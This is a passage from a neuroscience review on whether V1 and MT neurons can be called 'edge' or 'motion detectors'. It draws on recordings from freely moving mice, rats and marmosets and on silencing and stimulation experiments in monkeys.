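To see how vision and position combine, Parker and colleagues kept each neuron's visual model fixed and let position either add to or multiply its output. Both versions usually predicted firing better than vision alone. Multiplication did better than addition in most neurons, so position acts as another gain. Running speed and pupil size also improved the predictions. Speed mattered more than any single measure of position, but less than all of them together.

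This affects how a later stage might get rid of the gain. Take the invented cell again, call it A, and add cell B, which is identical except that it prefers borders tilted by 50°. If both have the same gain, it cancels out of the ratio of their firing rates, and the tilt is

$$\theta=25-6.25\,\log_2\frac{r_A}{r_B}.$$

A border at 25° drives both cells equally, so the ratio is 1 and the formula gives 25° whether the mouse stands or runs. If a turn of the eyes doubles the gain of A but not of B, the ratio becomes 2 and the formula gives 18.75° for the same border. In the recordings, different neurons responded more strongly at different eye and head positions, so comparing a few neighbours would not reliably remove the gain. A larger population might average out the errors, or a later stage might use position signals to correct them.

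The change in firing with eye position may also be useful to the mouse. An edge at one spot on the retina lies in different directions depending on where the eyes point. Theoretical work that Parker and colleagues cite shows that if neurons multiply their visual responses by eye position, a later stage can easily compute where something is relative to the body. If the mouse's brain uses V1 this way, the change in firing is part of the signal, and the readout claim "there is a vertical edge here on the retina" leaves out the edge's position relative to the body, which is what the later stage computes. These recordings don't show that any later stage does this.

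### What happens after each shift of gaze

A mouse in the arena briefly holds the image steady by turning its eyes against the movement of its head, then quickly shifts both to look somewhere else. Parker, Martins and colleagues studied these shifts in *A dynamic sequence of visual processing initiated by gaze shifts* (2023). Sharp, a co-author, includes the study in her 2024 dissertation, *The Impact of Active Sensing on Visual Processing in the Mouse*.

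V1 neurons responded much more to movements that shifted the gaze than to those in which the eyes cancelled out the turn of the head. Neurons that responded early after a gaze shift preferred coarse patterns, while those that responded later preferred fine ones, so V1 seems to process each new view from coarse to fine. This sequence of responses depended on light, and flashing a stimulus in front of a head-fixed mouse produced a similar one. An ordinary experiment on a restrained animal therefore predicted quite well how V1 would respond when a freely moving animal looked somewhere new.

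This result may be compatible with the finding that head turns affect V1 in the dark, although the two seem to conflict. Guitchounts and colleagues also found that in the light, V1 activity peaked after the head had reached its top speed, with about the delay expected of a visual response. New visual input could account for much of the activity in the light, on top of a signal from the motor system that is easier to detect in the dark. That doesn't explain why damage to M2 removed so much information about direction in the light as well. The experiments also used different species, and only the one on mice tracked the eyes.

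Sharp later recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that also receives signals from the eyes. Neurons near its surface behaved much like those in V1, but deeper ones kept responding to head movements in the dark. This suggests that the method would detect a strong motor signal if one were present.

### V1 while a rat makes a decision

The animals in the cages and the arena had no particular task, but Zhang and Zador (2023), in *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats*, gave rats a visual task. A rat put its nose into a central port, saw a cloud of flickering dots for half a second, and had to judge whether more of them were in the upper or lower half. It answered by going to one of two side ports, where a correct choice earned a drop of water. A camera tracked the rat's ears, and the trial ended early if the head moved out of position while the dots were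 on, so the rats learned to hold still on their own.

Of the neurons active while the dots were visible, 39% distinguished between upper and lower. During the walk to the side port, 47% of the active neurons fired differently depending on which side the rat had chosen, and during the outcome 66% distinguished a reward from no reward. Before the next dots appeared, the activity of nearly half still reflected the previous trial's choice. Choice is hard to separate from movement because the rat reports its decision by walking. But the same neurons often had different preferences when the rat walked back to the centre, so the direction of movement alone doesn't explain the result.

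Of the 51 neurons tuned to both the dots and the choice, 24 had preferences that didn't fit the rules of the task, such as preferring the upper dots but a side port that those dots didn't call for. Chance would produce about the same number. This goes against the assumption that one component has one function. These neurons carry several kinds of information at different moments, and knowing one doesn't help to guess the others.

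No single neuron distinguished the dots as well as the rat did, but small groups of 5 to 40 neurons carried reliable information about both the dots and the rest of the task. While difficult dots were on the screen, the activity of only about 2% of the neurons predicted which way the rat would go. If the rat's decision depended heavily on a few particular neurons in V1, random variation in their activity should have affected its choices more noticeably.

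Zhang and Zador also recorded from rats that watched a visual stimulus but had to base their decision on sound. V1 neurons in these rats represented the visual stimulus about as well as those in the other rats, but represented some other parts of the task much more weakly.

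## Recordings from monkeys that look and move freely

Mice see far less detail than people, so their V1 cells may be a poor guide to those of an animal with sharp vision. Humans and monkeys have a fovea, a small spot at the centre of the retina where vision is sharpest, and they point it at one thing after another with quick eye movements called saccades. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, found much the same types of V1 cell in lightly anaesthetised monkeys as in cats, though on average the monkey cells had smaller receptive fields and were more sensitive to changes in orientation.

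Gaze direction matters more when receptive fields are small. If a mouse's eye turns by 1°, a receptive field 15° wide still covers nearly the same part of the scene. The same turn can move a monkey's much smaller receptive field off an edge altogether.

### Looking without a fixation task

In most experiments on awake monkeys, the animal stares at a small target while stimuli appear elsewhere on the screen. Wurtz, who had trained monkeys to do this, reported in 1969 that V1 cells responded similarly whether the eye swept across a stimulus or the stimulus swept past a still eye. In *Visual responses in V1 of freely viewing monkeys* (1996), Livingstone, Freeman and Hubel let the monkeys look wherever they liked. They could estimate a cell's receptive field and preferred orientation from bursts of spikes, and the field stayed at the same place on the retina as the eyes moved.

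In *Feature-selective responses in macaque visual cortex follow eye movements during natural vision*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report that visual neurons' preferences for particular features followed the eyes, even after a monkey had looked at the same image for several seconds. They studied 13 monkeys that made 4.6 million fixations on natural images, and recorded from six areas, from V1 to the front of the inferior temporal cortex, where some neurons respond to faces. They were checking whether some neurons ignore eye jumps, since the world seems to stay still when our eyes move, or anticipate them, since cells in several visual areas shift their receptive fields around the time of a saccade. An "edge detector" that did either would sometimes respond to edges at the wrong place on the retina. The results support the response claim well beyond V1.

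Looking freely can still change how a cell responds. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022) flashed a natural scene while a monkey stared at a target, then let it look around the same picture for a few seconds. Of 217 V1 neurons in two macaques, 116 responded when the picture appeared and 187 responded when the eyes landed somewhere new. With flashed pictures alone, 74 of these 187 neurons would have seemed unresponsive. Among the 113 neurons that responded in both conditions, 69 reached their peak sooner after an eye movement than after a flash. Neurons in the upper layers of V1 also became more selective during free viewing, responding to fewer parts of the pictures.

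Ito and colleagues attribute these differences to predictions from later brain areas. Their data did not fit a simpler explanation, that monkeys choose to look at objects, which have more contrast. If that were the cause, the neurons that responded in both conditions should have fired more strongly at fixations, but they did not. The 74 others also did not need more contrast than the rest.

This is evidence against contrast as the main cause, but it doesn't show that prediction is the cause. A flashed picture follows a blank screen, whereas each fixation follows another view of the picture, so the cells start from different states, with a median baseline of 4.9 spikes per second before fixations and 1.7 before flashes. Each trial also had only one flash but about 14 to 18 fixations, so a weak response to fixations is easier to detect unless the statistical test accounts for the difference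 in number.

*Neural activity in areas V1, V2 and V4 during free viewing* reports recordings from 62 cells in one monkey. Activity was generally highest for flashed gratings and lowest when the monkey explored natural images. A cell's firing rate for its best grating therefore probably overestimates its rate during ordinary looking, even if the cell's preference stays the same.

### How gaze correction works

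To map a receptive field while the eyes move, an experimenter has to reconstruct the picture on the retina. Let $S(p,t)$ be the brightness of the screen at point $p$ and time $t$, and let $g(t)$ be the point the monkey is looking at. The brightness at a distance $u$ from the centre of gaze is then

$$I(u,t)=S\big(g(t)+u,\;t\big).$$

Once $I$ is available, the usual methods work, because the receptive field stays at the same $u$ wherever the monkey looks.

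The difficulty is measuring $g$. A constant error only shifts the map, but random errors blur it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the receptive field consists of light and dark stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ degrees, the contrast between the stripes in the map shrinks by a factor of roughly

$$e^{-2\pi^2s^2/\lambda^2}.$$

Suppose $s$ is a quarter of a degree. A mouse cell with $\lambda=20°$ then loses less than 1% of its contrast, and a monkey cell with $\lambda=2°$ loses 27%. A cell with $\lambda=0.5°$ loses more than 99%, so the experimenter could mistake a sharply tuned cell for one without a receptive field.

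Yates, Coop and colleagues (2023), in *Detailed characterization of neural selectivity in free viewing primates*, used this correction in marmosets, small South American monkeys that do not hold their gaze on a target for long. The marmosets looked wherever they wanted while flickering dots or gratings filled the screen. With an ordinary eye tracker, Yates and colleagues mapped the receptive fields of 189 of 322 V1 cells, usually from a few minutes of recording. Using gratings, they found clear tuning in 377 of 428 cells. Receptive field size varied across the visual field as it does in anaesthetised marmosets, and the range of preferred orientations resembled published results from cats and macaques.

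For cells at the very centre of vision, the researchers adapted a recently developed eye tracker that follows two reflections, one from the front of the cornea and one from the back of the lens, with a precision of 0.005°. The tracker still needed calibration, and a marmoset can't report exactly where it is looking. They therefore trained a convolutional network to predict the spikes of all the recorded neurons, and let the training adjust the calibration as well. The same correction has to work for every neuron in a session, so it is unlikely to produce a false receptive field for any one of them, even though it is based on the same neurons it is used to map. This method produced the first detailed map of how cells at the centre of vision respond across space and time.

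### Fidgeting and running

Neuroscientists used to think that body movements hardly affect the early visual areas. *Running into differences* (Psarou, Patel and Schölvinck, 2024) says it was a shock to find that running raises activity in mouse V1 so much. The older view has held up better in monkeys.

Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, filmed two head-fixed macaques that fidgeted while they did visual tasks. They fitted a model that predicted neural activity from the task, the stimulus and the movements in the videos, then checked how much worse its predictions were without the movements. When the monkeys held their gaze on a target, so that the experimenters knew what picture was on the retina, movements explained more than 0.1% of the variation in firing for only 15 of 293 V1 neurons. When the monkeys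 could look anywhere, the number rose to 246.

Most of this rise came from the eyes. Face movements accounted for it, while body movements added almost nothing, and the effect shrank when Talluri and colleagues removed the eye region from the video. When a monkey moves its eyes, the image on its retina changes, and its V1 neurons respond to the new image. An experimenter who didn't track the eyes could easily have concluded that these neurons respond to movement itself. The same mistake is possible in mice, although changes in the retinal image can't explain effects that persist in the dark.

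The macaques sat in a chair, so those recordings could not show how walking or running affects visual responses. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* reports recordings from two head-fixed marmosets that were rewarded for running on a treadmill, and compares them with public recordings from mice using the same analysis. Running raised the average response to a cell's preferred grating by 52% in the mice and lowered it by 10% in the marmosets. The marmosets' pupils grew by about 8% during running, so running probably did make the animals more alert.

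This difference matters for the readout claim. Doubling the firing of the invented cell that prefers vertical borders made a later neuron respond to tilts of up to 28° either side of vertical, instead of 13°. Multiplying the firing by 0.90 would narrow the range to about 8°, so the later neuron would still make errors, but smaller ones.

Those marmoset cells covered the centre of the visual field. In one marmoset, the experimenters also recorded from 147 cells that covered the periphery, and running raised these cells' responses by about 13%. The sample is small, but the result fits a suggestion that mouse V1 resembles the part of primate V1 that handles peripheral vision. The species difference may therefore partly be a difference between the fovea and the rest of the retina.

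Gain modulation also occurs in monkeys. In both mice and marmosets, the responses of many V1 neurons rose and fell together from trial to trial, but in marmosets these shared changes were smaller and had little to do with running. Attention also changes the gain. In one of Talluri and colleagues' macaques, attention affected visual neurons about ten times as much as the animal's movements did. A later stage that reads orientation from a single V1 cell in a monkey would need little correction for the monkey's movement, but it would still need to correct for other influences on the cell's firing.

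### Marmosets in an open arena

All these monkeys had their heads fixed. In the preprint *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a wireless device to record from electrodes in V1 while two freely moving marmosets explored an arena of 2 by 3 metres. Each marmoset wore an eye tracker that also filmed the scene in front of the animal. *Active vision in freely moving marmosets using head-mounted eye tracking* had tested this tracker by using it to reproduce standard V1 tuning in head-fixed marmosets.

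Like a mouse, a freely moving marmoset shifts its gaze with its eyes and head together, then holds the image steady by turning its eyes against the head. Li and colleagues recorded 743 V1 neurons, and the typical neuron fired less around a gaze shift and then more than usual. The drop was significant in 633 neurons and the rise in 697. (The preprint gives the latter as 92.5%, but 697 of 743 is 93.8%.)

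When a monkey's head is fixed, its saccades all take about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the rise is timed to the start of the saccade or to its end. Gaze shifts that involve the head vary much more in duration. Sorting them by duration showed that the drop was timed to the start of the shift and the rise to the start of the fixation. A model with this separate timing fitted most neurons better than one that tied both changes to the start of the shift.

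Li and colleagues then switched off the lights for five minutes at a time and covered the indicator lights on their equipment. The marmosets kept shifting their gaze, but only 19 of 304 neurons (6.3%) fired significantly less around gaze shifts, and 30 (9.9%) fired significantly more. Some of these are probably false positives, because the test counted any change of more than two standard errors and did not correct for the number of neurons. In mice, by contrast, widespread suppression around gaze shifts persists in the dark.

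This is good evidence that the responses to gaze shifts in marmoset V1 come mainly from visual input. It is weaker evidence about walking, because Li and colleagues left out the periods when the marmosets were walking. It also doesn't rule out movement signals elsewhere in the primate visual system. Other experimenters have found weak responses in V1 of head-fixed macaques when the animals made saccades in the dark, and clearer suppression in V4. If V4 receives an eye-movement signal that V1 mostly lacks, it could use that signal to interpret its input from V1.

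The most direct test of the response claim compared each cell's preferences in the two settings. With the marmoset's head fixed, Li and colleagues mapped each receptive field with flashing dots and measured the cell's tuning with gratings. From this they computed $F_{\text{pref}}$, a description of the orientations and spatial frequencies that the cell preferred. In the arena, they cut out the part of the video that fell on the receptive field at each fixation and computed the same kind of description, $F_{\text{RF}}$. They scored the match as

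$$D=\frac1N\sum_{m,n}F_{\text{RF}}(m,n)\,F_{\text{pref}}(m,n),$$

where $m$ and $n$ run over all $N$ combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency. The rise in firing was much larger for the best-matching third of fixations than for the worst-matching third. The drop hardly differed. A preference measured in a restrained monkey therefore helped to predict which glances would excite the cell when the monkey was free.

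The test is weaker evidence that "edge" is the right word. $F_{\text{RF}}$ measures how strong each frequency is but discards the positions of the light and dark parts, so it can't show whether an edge lies where the cell's receptive field requires it. In Li and colleagues' formula, a patch with more contrast also gets a higher score for every neuron, so contrast may explain part of the difference in firing. The researchers had also decorated the walls and floor with dots and gratings, much like the stimuli used to measure the tuning. Letting the marmosets move freely among leaves and branches would be a harder test.

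### Seeing through small eye movements

The eyes keep moving even during a fixation. They drift, usually by less than half a degree, and tremble by even smaller amounts. If an apparatus moves a picture with the eye so that it stays in one place on the retina, the picture fades within a few seconds, because most retinal cells respond mainly to changes in light.

Ahissar and Arieli (2012), in *Seeing via Miniature Eye Movements*, propose that the brain uses these movements to see fine detail. They build on earlier proposals, including one by Michele Rucci, and cite experiments by Rucci's group in which people saw less well when the image stayed still on the retina. Suppose the eye drifts sideways at speed $v$ across a vertical edge that has a tiny step in it, so that the upper half lies a distance $\delta$ to the right of the lower half. Retinal cells along the upper half cross the edge earlier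 or later than those along the lower half, with a time difference of

$$\Delta t=\frac{\delta}{v}.$$

At a drift speed of 100 arcminutes per second (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), a step of 0.3 arcminutes produces a timing difference of 3 milliseconds. People can see steps this small, although they are narrower than a single light-sensitive cell in the fovea. Ahissar and Arieli assume that human retinal cells time their spikes to within about a millisecond. They base this on recordings from other animals, some of which showed less precise timing.

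Under this proposal, a later stage of processing could use V1's "horizontal edge detectors" to find the exact shape of a vertical edge. A cell that prefers vertical edges adds up light along a vertical strip, so it responds almost equally to a straight edge and to one with tiny steps. Cells that prefer horizontal edges have receptive fields that lie across the vertical edge, one above another, and each fires when the edge reaches its own row. The later stage could recover the steps by comparing when these cells fire.

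The response claim still holds, because the vertical cells still fire most strongly at a vertical edge. The readout claim changes, because the information is carried partly by when a cell fires relative to its neighbours, and partly by cells that the label would exclude. Ahissar and Arieli don't claim to have disproved the usual view that firing rates carry fine detail, and they leave that question to experiments. They accept that firing rates would work well for coarser patterns.

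Pitkow, Sompolinsky and Meister (2007), in *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, treat drift as a nuisance instead. They showed people bars as small as half an arcminute by one arcminute and asked whether each was horizontal or vertical. Many people did well above chance, at least with the larger bars, although drift can move such a bar from one photoreceptor to the next in under a millisecond. Pitkow and colleagues designed a program that does the task from simulated retinal spikes without knowing how the eye moved. It keeps a running probability $P(S,x)$ that the bar has orientation $S$ and lies at position $x$. When a retinal cell at $y$ fires, the program updates every probability:

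$$P_{\text{new}}(S,x)\propto P_{\text{old}}(S,x)\,r_S(y-x),$$

where $r_S(y-x)$ is the rate at which that cell would fire if the bar were at $x$ with orientation $S$. Between spikes, the probabilities spread out to allow for drift:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t}=D\,\nabla^2P.$$

Here $D$ is a constant that measures how fast the eye drifts and is unrelated to the matching score above. Adding up $P$ over all positions gives the probability of each orientation. The program did about as well as people and much better than simpler programs that ignored eye movements.

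Pitkow and colleagues argue that a network in V1 could do something similar if its cells adjusted one another's gain. A cell's activity would then represent roughly how likely a bar of a given orientation is to be at a given place. This resembles Barlow's idea that firing represents certainty, except that the certainty depends on the neighbouring cells' recent input.

Both accounts are compatible with V1 cells that respond to oriented edges in the laboratory, so mapping another receptive field would not show which account is right. The experiments with still images don't show this either, because retinal cells respond less to an unchanging picture, which would harm vision under both accounts.

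### When behaviour chooses the stimulus

Free looking makes the role claim harder to test from recordings alone. Jones and Kording's formula takes the stimulus as its starting point, which is reasonable when an experimenter chooses the stimulus. A monkey that looks around chooses much of it for itself:

$$b_t\;\rightarrow\;s_{t+1}\;\rightarrow\;r_{t+1}\;\rightarrow\;b_{t+1}.$$

Its behaviour at one moment determines the picture on its retina at the next, which drives V1 and may influence where it looks afterwards.

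Ito and colleagues' monkeys fixated mostly on objects, and sometimes made several short saccades within one object before moving on. A V1 cell that responds to an object's outline would fire during many of these fixations. Its firing would therefore help predict that the next saccade will be short, even if other cells had already caused the monkey to explore that object. Better eye tracking would not settle whether the cell helps cause the short saccades, because the correlation between its firing and those saccades would be real either way.

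Li and colleagues can predict which glances will excite a cell, but they did not change any cell's firing to test whether the marmoset would then look somewhere else. Their recordings therefore can't rule out that a marmoset would explore the arena in the same way with that cell silent.

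## Silencing and stimulating cells while an animal behaves

To learn whether a marmoset would look around differently without a certain V1 cell, an experimenter has to change the cell's firing and watch what the marmoset does. Recordings alone can't show whether the firing influences a choice or results from it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* describes this problem in two other areas of the monkey brain. An animal may also not use some of its cells' tuning. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments, describes visual cells with consistent tuning for the offset between the two eyes' images even when the dark dots in one image match light dots in the other. Such displays give no coherent impression of depth.

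If an experimenter changes the cells' firing on a random half of the trials and shows the same stimuli in both halves, any reliable difference in behaviour comes from the intervention. Stimulation can support a readout claim as well as a role claim, because extra spikes may make the animal act as though a particular feature were present. Silencing mainly tests the role claim. If a judgement gets worse without certain cells, it depended on them, but the loss doesn't show what their spikes signalled to later stages.

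### Extra spikes in a motion area

The best-known success is in the monkey's motion area, MT, where more than 90% of cells each respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and neighbouring cells mostly favour the same direction. A fine electrode can therefore excite a small group of similar cells. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the results alongside related experiments.

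A monkey stared at a point while a cloud of dots appeared in the receptive field of the cells at the electrode. A certain percentage of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On half of the trials, a weak current of 200 pulses per second flowed for as long as the dots were visible. The probability that the monkey reports the cells' preferred direction follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

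$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta c+\gamma m)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the percentage of dots moving together, counted as negative when they move opposite to the preferred direction, and $m$ is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. The constant $\alpha$ is the monkey's bias, $\beta$ its sensitivity to the dots and $\gamma$ the effect of the current. Turning on the current has the same effect as adding $\gamma/\beta$ percent of dots moving in the preferred direction. In two of the experiments this was 7.7% and 20.1%.

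Salzman's team stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those 30, the current shifted the monkey's judgements towards the direction the cells preferred. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least 29 of 30 would go towards the preferred direction about three times in a hundred million.

The current probably did not just push the eyes towards one of the lights, because the lights' positions varied across experiments and were not tied to a direction of motion. In one case, cells at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating the two sites shifted the judgements in opposite directions. The effect largely disappeared when the dots appeared outside the stimulated cells' receptive field.

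Damaging a small part of MT raised the percentage of dots that a monkey needed by a factor of three to eight, but only on the side of the visual field that this MT covers. The monkey could still judge the orientation of a stationary grating. Newsome and colleagues point out that the lesion result alone could mean that MT merely keeps some other area active. The stimulation result makes this unlikely, since a general boost to another area would not favour a particular direction.

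Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulating MT sped up choices of the stimulated cells' preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one. Later stages seem to use the cells' spikes as evidence, weighed against other evidence, which is close to what the label "motion detector" implies about how their output is used.

The label has limits even here. About half the sites showed no significant effect. The team had also chosen a display that drives MT cells strongly and gives other kinds of cell little useful information. Newsome and colleagues say their results don't imply that most motion perception relies on MT.

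Many MT cells are also tuned for depth, which is why Burnston objected to saying simply that MT represents motion. DeAngelis and Newsome, in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004), compared how stimulation affected judgements of direction and of depth. In one monkey, where the pattern was especially clear, stimulating sites with weak depth tuning strongly affected direction judgements and hardly affected depth judgements. Stimulating sites with strong depth tuning did the reverse. The cells at both kinds of site prefer a direction of motion, so a researcher who tested them only with moving dots would give them all the same label.

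Tuning for a combination of features can also predict the effect of stimulation. In *A causal role for V5/MT neurons coding motion-disparity conjunctions*, two macaques judged which way a cylinder of dots was turning, which requires both motion and depth information. Stimulating sites tuned to a particular combination of the two shifted the judgements as if the display had contained more of that combination. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* reports that, in the same task, the strength of the effect varies with the reward on offer, so it is not a fixed property of the site.

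### Orientation-tuned cells in V1

Newsome and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could show the same for cells that prefer an orientation. An electrode is poorly suited to this in mice, because V1 cells with different preferred orientations are mixed together and the current would excite all of them. James Marshel and colleagues used light instead in *Cortical Layer-Specific Critical Dynamics Triggering Perception* (2019). They gave V1 neurons a protein that makes a cell fire when light hits it, measured each neuron's preferred orientation, and used a hologram to aim light at individual neurons they had chosen.

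The head-fixed mice had learned to lick for a grating at one orientation and to hold back for one at right angles to it. When Marshel and colleagues activated neurons that preferred one of the two orientations, the mice tended to respond as they would to the corresponding grating, and could do so with no grating on the screen. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that the rest of the brain uses activity in these cells as a signal of orientation.

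The result supports a label for a group of cells rather than a single cell. Once the number of activated neurons passed a critical level, many other neurons with related tuning also became active, so the activity that guided the mouse included cells the light had not reached. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* cites evidence that a rodent can notice the activation of even a single cortical neuron. But that is much less than seeing a vertical line, and nobody has shown that activating one V1 cell can make an animal see one. The task also used gratings, so its results can't distinguish an edge detector from a filter.

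*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* used a decoder trained on visual areas' responses to real gratings to classify the activity that followed stimulation of V1 neurons with a shared orientation preference. The mouse was shown nothing during the stimulation. The classification tests whether orientation-specific activity spreads beyond the stimulated cells. There was no behavioural test, so a successful classification leaves open what role the cells play in the animal's behaviour.

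According to Cicmil and Krug, when a surgeon stimulates a patient's V1, the patient usually reports a small spot of light, called a phosphene, "like a star in the sky", rather than an edge. A few patients described something longer, "like half a matchstick at arm's length". The spot appears where maps of V1 predict and moves when the patient's eyes move, which fits the part of the "edge detector" label that specifies a place on the retina. The lack of orientation in most reports is weak evidence against the rest of the label, because an electrode on the surface of the brain excites many cells with every preferred orientation, and their signals may cancel out.

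### When training changes the role

Experiments on depth judgements in monkeys show that a cell's role can change while its tuning stays the same, so the role does not follow from the tuning.

Uka and DeAngelis (2006), in *Linking Neural Representation to Function in Stereoscopic Depth Perception*, compared two depth-judgement tasks. In the coarse task, a flat surface of dots was clearly nearer or farther than the point the monkey was looking at, but stray dots made it hard to see. In the fine task, a disc of moving dots lay slightly in front of or behind a surrounding ring, with no stray dots. Temporarily silencing cells in visual area MT with injections of the drug muscimol impaired the coarse judgements but not the fine ones.

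Cicmil and Krug report that stimulation produced the same difference between tasks. A current in MT biased coarse depth judgements but not fine ones, although some MT cells were sensitive enough to account for the monkey's performance on the fine task. Uka and DeAngelis suggest that this is because most MT cells signal depth relative to the point of gaze, whereas the fine task requires comparing two surfaces. On the evidence so far, the label could still hold if the cells' tuning were described more carefully.

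That defence fails for the next result. Chowdhury and DeAngelis, in *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT* (2008), first confirmed that silencing MT impaired performance on the coarse depth task in monkeys that had learned only that task. They then trained the same monkeys on the fine task, after which silencing MT impaired neither task. Recordings showed that learning the fine task had not altered the responses of MT neurons. The claim about MT's role in the coarse task had therefore become false, even though the claim about what its neurons respond to was still true.

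Chowdhury and DeAngelis favour a change of readout as the explanation. On their account, MT was of little use for the fine task, so the stages that make the decision came to rely on a better source, possibly V4 or the inferotemporal cortex. That source could also support the coarse task when the monkeys returned to it. In a commentary on the experiment, *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*, Wallisch and Movshon (2008) note that these monkeys had also learned to judge motion, which engages MT. They suggest that monkeys trained first on texture might never have used MT for depth. They trace the surprise at the result to "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", whose title implies that a cell selective for a feature exists to support responses to that feature.

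Depth may be an easy case for this kind of switch, because many visual areas contain cells tuned for it, while motion signals are strong in only a few. But Liu and Pack (2017), in *The contribution of area MT to visual motion perception depends on training*, found a similar dependence on training for motion. Depending on what the monkeys had practised, silencing MT either severely impaired their judgements or made little detectable difference, and stimulating it either biased the judgements or only added noise. They concluded that training shifts the readout of motion between MT and earlier areas.

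*No Effect of Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Over hMT+* cites recordings from macaques that learned a motion task. The properties of their MT neurons did not change with learning, but an area closer to the decision did. This fits a shift in readout, although Liu and Pack silenced MT in different monkeys.

*Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes a similar result in people, from experiments that used magnetic pulses through the skull to disrupt a brain area. In untrained people, disrupting the human counterpart of MT impaired motion judgements when 40% of the dots moved together, and disrupting the area V3a impaired them when all the dots did. After people had practised with dots that all moved together, disrupting V3a impaired both kinds of judgement, and disrupting the counterpart of MT impaired neither.

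Training can also change how the brain uses a site in V1. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which Amy Ni and John Maunsell taught monkeys to detect a tiny current at one spot in V1. As the monkeys improved, they got worse at seeing faint stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining them to see those stimuli reversed both changes, so lasting damage from the electrode is an unlikely cause. Nobody measured the tuning of the cells at that spot before and after training, so it is unknown whether it changed.

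These results are a problem for functional labels because nearly every animal in this literature has practiced for thousands of trials. A claim such as "MT cells serve depth perception" may be true of a monkey one month but not the next.

### Activity that follows a decision

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) helps to control where a monkey looks. While a monkey watches moving dots and decides where to look, many LIP cells gradually fire faster if it is going to look towards their part of the visual field. Their firing rises more quickly when the motion is stronger. Because this closely resembles the accumulation of evidence, many researchers thought that the decision forms in LIP, or at least that it can be read from activity there.

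Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested LIP and MT in the same task. They measured each cell's choice probability, which compares two trials with identical dots, one in which the monkey chose the cell's preferred option and one in which it chose the other. It is the chance that the cell fired more on the first, so 0.5 means its firing was unrelated to the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Based on these numbers alone, one would expect silencing LIP to do more harm than silencing MT.

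The team injected muscimol to silence the cells and used nearby electrodes to confirm that they had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% on average over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the monkeys' choices. The monkeys also did not start to rely more on the early or the late part of the display, as they might have if LIP had been storing the evidence.

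Silencing LIP with the drug did affect a different task, in which the monkeys remembered the positions of two targets and looked at whichever they liked. They chose the target on the affected side less often, and when they did choose it, their eyes landed about a third of a degree farther from it. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* tested choices made with the eyes and with the hand, and concluded that LIP's contribution is largely specific to one kind of movement. The evidence therefore supports "helps to choose where to look" better than "decides which way the dots are moving" as a description of LIP's role.

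Other areas might have compensated for the silenced LIP, however. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of recovery within and across sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP covers, so that the other hemisphere would be less able to compensate, and performance still held up.

Danique Jeurissen and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022). They trained four monkeys, two to judge the direction of moving dots and two to judge which of two targets had appeared first. They mapped the full extent of the LIP cells that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over a large area. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere disturbed the monkeys' decisions, but the effect faded within a session and weakened over successive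 sessions. This suggests that LIP normally contributes to the decision, but that the brain soon compensates when it is silenced. Both sets of results indicate that a choice probability of 0.70 is a poor guide to how much an animal's decisions would suffer if the cells were silenced.

Researchers have begun to use silencing to find out where such correlations come from. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, published in 2026, compares choice-related signals in MT and V4 before and after local silencing. These signals are slow electrical fluctuations that reflect the activity of many cells. If a correlation remains after the local cells stop firing, it must come from somewhere else.

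### What an intervention can hide

A lack of effect is hard to interpret even without recovery. Suppose a decision combines several sources of evidence with independent errors, and source $i$ alone would give a sensitivity of $d_i$. The best possible combination has a sensitivity of

$$d=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_n^2}.$$

With ten equally good sources, losing one lowers $d$ by about 5%. The 21 sessions with LIP silenced were too few to reliably detect a loss that small. If two sources are copies of each other, errors included, losing one doesn't lower $d$ at all, even if the brain was using both. Cummins's kidney example illustrates the same point.

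The brain can compensate quickly for lost or silenced cells. Newsome and colleagues' monkey was back to normal within a week of a small MT lesion, though a monkey that lost all of MT on one side never fully recovered. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), Christopher Fetsch and colleagues used light to silence small groups of similarly tuned MT cells. This biased the monkeys' choices and confidence in the way expected from the cells' tuning. The effect weakened over tens of minutes, though some compensation took less than a second. Averaging over a long session would therefore have underestimated what these cells do in an undisturbed brain.

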